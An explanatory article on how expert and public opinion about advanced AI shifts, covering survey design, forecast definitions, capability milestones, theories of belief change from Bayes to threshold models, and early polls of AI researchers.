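# How expert and public opinion about advanced AI changes, and what changes it

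## What counts as a change of opinion about advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence loosely means computer systems that would match or exceed people at most or all intellectual work. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can build such systems, how soon, and what would follow. The argument reached a wide public only after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Expectations have changed since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI. Some well-informed people watched the same developments and kept their earlier views.

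"Opinion has shifted" can mean several things. A person may have changed only one belief about AI. A group's average may have moved because different people now belong to the group. Or a survey's organisers may have changed the question or the mailing list.

### Four separate beliefs

Journalists often run together four beliefs that a person can hold independently:

- what AI systems can do now;
- when AI of some stated level will arrive (a forecast of this kind is a timeline, usually the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance);
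- whether the effects will be good or bad;
- how much the issue matters compared with others, which pollsters call salience.

Suppose a mathematician sees a model prove a lemma she had been stuck on for a month, and immediately revises her view of what AI can do now. She may still keep her old date for human-level AI, because she thinks the hard part is running a long project or handling the physical world. Her opinion on whether AI will do more good than harm may not change, and she may still vote on health care at the next election.

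People who write their views out carefully tend to keep these beliefs separate. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that AI is in a certain sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, but gives only a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. It gives a separate 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. A stronger model could bring the first date forward while a new law lengthened the delay after it. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and its effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

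People can also agree about what AI can do now and still disagree about what it will do later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading models now beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and that experts still disagree about how far and how soon AI will advance further in specialised fields.

Opinion about when advanced AI will arrive can also change while opinion about its effects stays the same. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. Between its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents' combined estimate of when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled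 103 researchers, too few to represent the field. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost half expected good long-run effects, yet nearly four in ten wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down.

Salience is the easiest of the four to miss, because a direct question hides it. People asked for the probability of human extinction from AI can give a number even if they would never have raised the subject themselves. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers described their worries in their own words, the coder who read the thousands of answers found concerns more varied and more immediate than extinction. That finding is compatible with a median answer of 5% when researchers are asked directly about extinction. The Pew Research Center's polls, which ask Americans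 whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI, give evidence about expected effects but not about timing.

### Conversion and replacement

All the survey figures above describe groups. A group's average can move because its members change what they believe (conversion) or because its membership changes (replacement).

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 accept the claim that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years. Over the next few years 40 newcomers join, and 24 of them accept the claim. Now 44 of the 140 researchers accept it, so acceptance has risen from 20% to 31% though nobody has changed their mind. Acceptance would also have risen from 20% to 31% if nobody had joined or left the field and 11 of the other 80 original researchers had changed their minds.

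| | First survey of the field | Second survey of the field | Second interview with the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers join, nobody converts | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Nobody joins, 11 people convert | 20% | 31% | 31% |

A repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, yields only the first two columns of figures, and those are identical. A panel survey uses the same people each time, so it also yields the last column. It can also show changes that cancel out. A net gain of 11 could mean that 15 people took up the claim and 4 gave it up, but a cross-section would show only the net gain. People leaving the group also counts as replacement. If 35 of the 80 who reject the claim retire, the 20 who accept it make up 31% of the 65 who remain.

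Researchers with only cross-sectional surveys can partly separate changes of opinion from changes in who responds by asking respondents when they entered the field. If those who entered before 2016 give the same answers in every wave, newcomers probably explain any overall rise. The method depends on each wave sampling comparable members of the older group, which is a large assumption in a fast-growing field with low response rates.

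A survey's average answer also depends on who is invited. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Such a change can move the average even if nobody in the field changes their mind and nobody joins or leaves it. So can a change in where researchers publish. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the most recent AI Impacts survey, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

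The usual weakness of panels, according to *How common is opinion change* (Vaisey, 2023), is that they cover a shorter span of years than the long-running cross-sections. A panel that never recruits new members also misses newcomers to the field. In the case in the first row of the table, it would show no change even though the field had become markedly more accepting.

Even when the same person gives a different answer in a later interview, their opinion may not have changed. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, contrast two accounts of why answers change. In the "active updating" account, people take in new information and their opinions shift durably. In the "settled dispositions" account, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers vary around it under passing influences such as last week's news. Two interviews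 are not enough to tell these accounts apart. If a respondent gives a 20% chance in one year and 40% in the next, a third answer near 40% suggests a lasting revision, while a return to 20% suggests a temporary fluctuation.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

AI Impacts uses two measures of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and judge only whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

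In the December 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, researchers' 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts puts one question to some respondents and the other to the rest, so the gap is largely a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how the same thing is asked about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) explains that before the FAOL question, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured the hardest case, they may well name a later year. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to FAOL requiring economic deployment,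 but the wording of the question rules out that requirement.

A label can also stay the same while its meaning changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used two definitions of HLMI. People being re-interviewed got the original AI Impacts definition, while a new sample got an easier one, which required machines to collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An earlier forecast date from the new sample would therefore not be evidence that people had changed their minds.

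The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is even less precise. It generally means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ on how much work, which people, and whether performance alone is enough. Sarma and colleagues mostly define it in terms of "most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI tests, requires that a system can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Some forecasters compare machines with the best human professionals instead of typical ones. Two people can therefore agree on every observable fact about a system but disagree on whether it is AGI.

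A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term through contests with questions about world events, most of which were settled within months. Skill at such questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

### A short list of milestones

Later findings are easier to interpret alongside the dates of capability milestones. A capability milestone is a dated, public demonstration that an AI system can do something it could not do before.

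- May 1997: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Until 2015 no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers already had access to similar models, so the novelty lay largely in free public use.
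- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 and put its score on a simulated bar exam at around the top 10% of test-takers. The figure for its predecessor was around the bottom 10%.
- July 2025: experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is gold-medal level. DeepMind's 2024 entry had scored 28, one point short of gold.
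- September 2026: OpenAI reported 98% for its model GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 6%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, under the test's standard conditions, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records. The best frontier model had managed about 0.5% at the launch in March 2026.

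Both 2026 comparisons need care. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, from Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, describes the original Tier 4 set of 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and so a weaker source, puts an earlier model, GPT-5.5, at roughly 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. If that is right, part of the climb from 6% to 98% came from correcting the test. The corrections cannot explain most of the climb, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that GPT-5 Pro had already scored 13% on the old set, about double the launch score.

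On ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model makes a large difference to the score. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own method for carrying the model's working memory from one step to the next, but ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing companies. Even such a high score left room for different conclusions. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

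### Why the order of events does not show the cause

It is difficult to tell whether a milestone caused the shift in opinion that followed it, as the 13-year move in the AI Impacts forecast shows. The group polled researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely reported. The second survey also used a longer list of venues and a new question order. Any of these could have moved the average, and two surveys are not enough to work out how much each contributed, or whether researchers' forecasts were already shifting to earlier dates before ChatGPT. Opinion may also influence milestones, since rising expectations attract the money that pays for the next one.

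Comparisons between different surveys are even weaker evidence of a change of opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard University about the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The surveys were more than two years apart, but the paper also lists other differences that could explain the gap. The event's audience was self-selected and came from a different population, the question included an added phrase, and respondents chose a band instead of giving any number they liked.

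Comparing answers given closer together rules out some of these rival explanations. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, during which OpenAI announced o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. The questions stayed the same, and the answers given before and after the announcement were only weeks apart, but they came from different people. Of the 421 respondents, those who replied in January may have followed AI less eagerly than those who replied in the first week, or the news about o3 may have drawn them to the survey.

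## Theories of how individuals and professions change their minds

Psychologists, historians and sociologists developed their main theories of opinion change long before ChatGPT, by studying subjects such as hybrid maize, the death penalty and the origin of species. The theories describe different mechanisms, which produce different patterns of change. If evidence changes people's minds, the people most surprised by a capability milestone should revise their views most. If a profession changes mainly because its older members retire, age should predict who holds which view. Several mechanisms can operate at once.

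### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

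The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each think there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2035. They then read that a model has reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

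| | Chance of the gold medal if human-level AI is coming by 2035 | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 0.117 to 1 | about 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.167 to 1 | about 14% |
| Carla | 45% | 5% | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Anna thinks competition mathematics is a narrow skill that computers would have mastered anyway. Carla thought that only something close to general reasoning could master it. All three started with the same forecast, read the same news and did the calculation correctly, but they now disagree widely about the future because they disagree about what a gold medal indicates.

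Experts can defend very different likelihood ratios because Bayes' rule does not supply them. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who used the solar eclipse of 1919 to test Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. Photographs from one telescope in Brazil supported Newton's theory, and Eddington dismissed them as the product of a faulty instrument. Strevens argues that Eddington broke no objective rule of evidence, because there is no such rule for interpreting data. Someone who suspects that an AI model saw the test questions during training has similar freedom in deciding how much weight to give a high score.

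Reaching a milestone that a person confidently expected should change their mind very little. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2035 a 10% chance and is 95% sure that the gold medal will come this year. Even if human-level AI by 2035 were impossible without the medal, news of the medal could raise their estimate only to 10/95, or about 10.5%. If the medal did not come, their estimate could fall to zero. They had already made most of the upward revision when they came to expect the medal. People who knew that Google DeepMind's 2024 system had missed gold by one point therefore had less to learn from the 2025 result than people who did not.

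The fact that a result did not change someone's mind is therefore weak evidence about how open-minded they are. A sceptic who considers the task irrelevant and an enthusiast who expected the result will both keep their views.

Small revisions can add up. Five milestones with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise Ben's probability from 10% to 46%, provided he learned something new from each. Five high scores by one model on similar tests are closer to a single piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios would count that evidence several times.

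Experiments show that people depart from this kind of reasoning in both directions, sometimes giving new evidence too little weight and sometimes too much. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), by the psychologist Ward Edwards, describes a test with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that a group was 70% lawyers and others that it was 70% engineers. After reading a short character sketch of one member, participants largely ignored these proportions when judging that member's profession.

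Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler offer a way to reconcile such results in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025). Their participants made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If that carries over to AI, a minor product announcement will move opinion too much, and a result with a likelihood ratio of 9 will move it too little.

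The Bayesian account predicts that opinion about AI will jump after surprises and move little after milestones that most people had forecast. Age and group membership should make no difference among people with the same priors and information. Expertise should matter, but it could lead people to revise their views either less or more than others do. Developers who had already used OpenAI's earlier models had less reason than the public to revise their views when ChatGPT came out. Specialists might revise their views most after an obscure mathematics result, because only they know how hard it was.

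### Motivated reasoning and group identity

People who have a stake in a question sometimes reason toward the answer they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people cannot simply believe what they like, because they want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their desires influence their beliefs indirectly, by affecting which memories they search and how hard they examine unwelcome arguments.

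In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. The experimenters swapped the research methods between the two findings, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method. Students on each side still rated the study that agreed with them as better, and they reported being more convinced of their views than before.

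Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes much of this to group loyalty, which he calls identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion goes against their group's can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. Kahan therefore argues that interpreting evidence the way one's group does is sensible for the individual, though harmful collectively. He adds that people who are good at reasoning about evidence should also be good at interpreting it to fit their group's view.

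Kahan and colleagues tested this last claim in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), with about 1,100 Americans. Participants had to interpret a small table of results by comparing ratios, because the raw counts were misleading. Some were told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. When the table was about the skin cream, people who scored well on a numeracy test did much better than the rest. When it was about the gun ban, their advantage was large if the right answer suited their politics and small if it did not.

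Later work has weakened the strong form of the theory. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) did not find the link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 participants corrections of politicians' misstatements on 52 issues. They found almost no cases in which a correction made people more confident of the error. People of both parties generally moved towards the facts.

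Biased ratings of evidence are also hard to interpret, as Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook argued in 2020. A person with strong prior beliefs has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts them, just as an engineer has reason to doubt a thermometer that reads 60°C in a cool room. The bias may therefore be ordinary Bayesian reasoning from different prior beliefs. To show that motivation causes it, an experimenter has to vary what people want to be true while holding their existing beliefs fixed, and few experiments do that.

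Applied to AI, the theory predicts that opinions will follow professional or political camps and that each camp will interpret the same milestone differently. Kahan's strong version predicts that the technically able members of opposing camps will disagree most. People on both sides have motives. A linguist who has spent a career arguing that language requires innate rules has something to lose if a model learns language without them, while an employee with shares in an AI company gains from high expectations. Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts, which is a charge of motivated reasoning, but showing that a person has a motive does not show that it produced their opinion. The effect should appear only once a view about AI signals membership in a group, so it matters how quickly parties and professions take sides.

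### Whether professions convert or replace their members

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the important changes in science happen in communities of scientists who share methods and standards. A paradigm, in his main sense, is a past achievement that a field uses as its model of a good problem and a good solution. Most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles within the paradigm. Results that don't fit the paradigm are anomalies. When enough of them accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field may adopt a rival.

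Kuhn made the controversial claim that supporters of rival paradigms judge by standards their own paradigm has taught them, so no experiment forces either side to give in. He compared the change of view to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit. Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774, never accepted Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and defended the old theory until his death in 1804. Kuhn thought that Priestley had held out unreasonably long, but that there was no point at which his resistance became illogical.

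Kuhn supported his theory with historical cases. Critics have objected that he chose cases that suited it and exaggerated how cut off the rival sides were from each other. If he is right, disputes about AI will often be about which standards to apply. For example, two researchers can agree on a model's exam results but have no shared test for whether it understands the subject. The theory also predicts long resistance followed by a fairly quick change, led by the young and by people new to the field.

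The physicist Max Planck gave a simpler account in his autobiography. He wrote that a new scientific truth rarely wins by converting its opponents, and usually wins because they die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In the terms used above, he thought science changes almost entirely by replacement. Kuhn quoted the remark but expected both conversion and replacement, with scientists converting a few at a time until the last holdouts had died.

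David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim quantitatively in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They searched the writings and letters of several dozen British scientists who were adults when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, to find when each accepted that species evolve. About three-quarters had done so by 1869, far too many in ten years for deaths to explain. Those who still rejected evolution in 1869 were nearly a decade older on average, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it.

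Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this study, some stressing the age gap and others the small share of variation that age explained. Both figures can be right because the groups' ages overlapped heavily. Many older scientists accepted evolution and some young ones did not, so a scientist's age was a poor guide to his opinion. An article in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, sides with those who see no real effect of age on the acceptance of new ideas, and quotes the philosopher K. Brad Wray: "Planck's principle is a myth".

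The age pattern was reversed in geology. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. He argues that backing a theory while it is still controversial can damage a career, and that an established scientist is better able to take that risk. Once the theory has a large following, he argues, the risk disappears and younger scientists accept it faster.

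Age does seem to affect whether researchers try out a new idea, which is different from accepting it. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, a study of the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the laboratory.

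*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the most thorough test of what happens when old leaders die. The economists identified 452 scientists, out of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to sort the literature into small subfields around each star's recent papers. They then matched each subfield that had lost its star with similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and compared how they changed. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more credible that the deaths caused the later difference.

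After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the increase had fully offset the decrease. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they mostly did not cite the star's work.

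The details of this finding fit Planck's claim poorly, even though it appears to support him. Most of the added papers came from researchers who had previously worked in other subfields and were not necessarily young. The effect was concentrated in subfields whose stars died relatively early, and it was small and uncertain where the star died old. The new papers did not generally overturn established views in the subfield. The study also measured publication, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

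The stars do not appear to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant-review panel in the five years before death, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. There is weaker evidence that after a star died, collaborators in influential positions could keep outsiders away.

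"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" warns against applying its results on the deaths of eminent life scientists to fields organised differently. It suggests that where research needs scarce and expensive equipment, a field's course after such a death will depend on who controls that equipment. A few companies own most of the computers needed for research on the largest AI models, so the death or retirement of a prominent sceptic might open less room for newcomers than it would in biology.

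If Planck's claim is literally true, older AI researchers will keep their views, and the field's average opinion will change no faster than people enter and leave. That could still be quick in a fast-growing field. But the record on Darwin suggests that much of the change will come from researchers changing their minds, and that age will only weakly predict an individual's opinion.

### How a view spreads

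People learn much of what they believe about technical subjects from others. Sociologists have studied how this happens by tracking how new products spread through a population.

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) brought together research on how new ideas and products spread. A founding study was Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's survey of 259 Iowa farmers, published in 1943. All but two of the farmers had adopted hybrid seed maize by 1941, but this took more than a decade even though the seed gave clearly better harvests. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, then gave most weight to their neighbours' experience when deciding whether to use it. A graph of cumulative adoption in such cases is S-shaped. It rises slowly while few people have tried the product, steepens as adopters talk to others, and flattens when hardly anyone remains to persuade. Rogers found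 no consistent relation between age and early adoption.

An S-shaped adoption curve does not prove that people influenced each other. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel reported that doctors with many professional ties were quicker to prescribe a new antibiotic, tetracycline, and concluded that the drug spread through contact between colleagues. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the data in 2001 and accounted for the drug companies' advertising, the apparent effect of colleagues vanished. Doctors had adopted the drug at similar times partly because the same advertisements had reached them at similar times. ChatGPT's release reached whole professions within weeks, so it is easy to mistake a shared reaction to the release for influence between colleagues.

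For *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, to find out who influenced their opinions on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They argued that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. These leaders were ordinary members of the circles they influenced, and the woman others consulted about fashion was often not the one they consulted about politics. If opinions about AI spread in a similar way, a mathematician would be more likely to revise her view after a colleague found a model useful in a proof than after an announcement by the company that built it, and opinions would change department by department. This is hard to test because colleagues resemble each other to begin with, so a cluster of like-minded people may have formed without any persuasion.

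The political scientist John Zaller emphasized the influence on public opinion of elites whom most citizens never meet. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader, party or expert that people adopt instead of judging a matter themselves. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller argued that a message changes someone's opinion only if they both receive and accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at rejecting those that conflict with their existing loyalties.

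Suppose 10% of the least attentive people hear a new argument, and 90% of those who hear it accept it. Among moderately attentive people, 50% hear it and 50% of those accept it. Among the most attentive, 90% hear it and 10% of those accept it. Then 9% of the least attentive group, 25% of the middle group and 9% of the most attentive group change their minds. The middle group changes most, even though the most attentive people are more likely to hear the argument and the least attentive are more likely to accept it once they hear it.

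Zaller's main example was American opinion on the Vietnam War. Early on, when leaders of both parties backed the war, the best-informed liberals and conservatives were the most supportive. After liberal leaders turned against it, well-informed liberals did too, while well-informed conservatives largely continued to support it. The gap between liberals and conservatives was smaller among less attentive people.

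Attentive citizens, then, should be closest to the consensus when political leaders agree about AI, and should be the first to divide when the parties do. This pattern would not show why people followed the cue. A voter may trust a senator out of loyalty, but someone with no time to read technical papers can also reasonably treat a respected scientist's warning as evidence.

### Hidden views and thresholds

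An opinion that spreads in public may have existed in private for years. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure, and he applies the same idea to beliefs. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes a person weighing the relief of speaking honestly against the harm to their reputation. Each person who speaks reduces that harm for the next, so a small event can lead many people to reveal opinions they had hidden.

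Kuran's leading case is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. *Now Out of Never* (1991) cites a survey, taken a year after the revolution, in which 76% of East Germans said it had taken them completely by surprise. If most people had concealed their discontent, each would have underestimated how many others shared it. The theory explains why hardly anyone predicted the revolution, but it is hard to test. Before a change, researchers can't see concealed opinions either, and afterwards, people who claim that they had always held the new view may be misremembering.

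The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how such chains unfold when people differ in how much support they need before acting. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter used riots as his illustration but listed many other applications, including strikes, voting and the adoption of new products.

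In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people have now acted, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will act after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet one produces a riot of 100 people and the other a single broken window. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens with one troublemaker. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate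 outcomes".

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when the share that has joined equals the share willing to join at that level. Granovetter also considered a more realistic crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. In a large crowd of this kind, a small change in the spread of thresholds can greatly change the outcome. The riot stalls at about 4% of the crowd when the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins when it is 13, even though the average threshold is the same.

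In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that Granovetter offered no empirical test, and they question his assumption that people act exactly when the count reaches their threshold. In their version, a person grows more likely to act as the number of participants approaches the threshold, and may drop out again later. With one of the settings they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining at the next step. The altered crowd has two such people, so the riot soon gets past the gap that stopped it in Granovetter's version. In their simulations, a little randomness of this kind removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators.

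Experiments confirm that early choices by others can change a collective result. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) sorted thousands of people into separate groups on a website where they could download unknown songs. When participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, different songs became hits in different groups, and the outcome was harder to predict than when participants saw no counts. Song quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly.

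Threshold models apply to yes-or-no decisions whose drawbacks depend on how many other people make the same choice. Examples include signing an open letter about AI risk, or telling colleagues that human-level AI may be near if that remark would once have sounded foolish. The models do not apply to a probability given in an anonymous questionnaire, because nobody sees it. Many people could sign a letter after a single change in who was willing to sign first, without any change in what the signatories believed.

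A sudden change in public statements after a milestone could reflect either Bayesian updating or a cascade in which people reveal opinions they had been hiding. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing public statements with anonymous answers. The anonymous answers should change first if people had been hiding their views, and at the same time as the public statements if the milestone persuaded them. Differences by age are less useful for telling theories apart, because most theories predict only small ones.

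| Theory | Sudden or gradual change | Age | Expertise | Peer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Sudden after a surprise, slight after an expected milestone | No effect given the same priors and information | Experts move less on what they foresaw, more on results only they can judge | Matters only as a source of information |
| Identity-protective cognition | Slow, with camps drawing apart | No direct effect | On the strong version, ability widens the gap | Strong effect |
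| Kuhn's paradigms | Long resistance, then fairly quick change | The young and newcomers lead | Specialists in the old methods hold out longest | Change runs through schools of thought |
| Planck's claim | As fast as members enter and leave | Strong effect, with older members unmoved | Established opponents do not convert | Generations matter more than colleagues |
| Diffusion and opinion leaders | S-shaped | Weak or no effect | People whom peers consult on the topic lead | Strong effect, along personal ties |
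| Elite cues | Follows changes among leaders | No direct effect | The attentive mirror agreement or division among leaders most closely | Party and other loyalties matter |
| Hidden views and thresholds | Long quiet, then a sudden change or none | Secure senior people may speak first | Matters if expertise makes speaking safer | Strong effect, through who has already spoken |

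## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly identical questions about the future of AI four times since 2016. Earlier pollsters had each surveyed a small group once, with question wording of their own.

### Early polls

In 1973, the journal *Nature* published one of the first polls of AI researchers, by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field. Michie had asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Almost all of them answered 20 years, 50 years or more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or the early 2020s. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of respondents thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

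Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation indistinguishable from a human's. People who attend such a conference are more likely than most computer scientists to think artificial general intelligence is feasible.

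*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) showed how much survey results depend on which group is asked. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups the same questions. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome |
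|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All four | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

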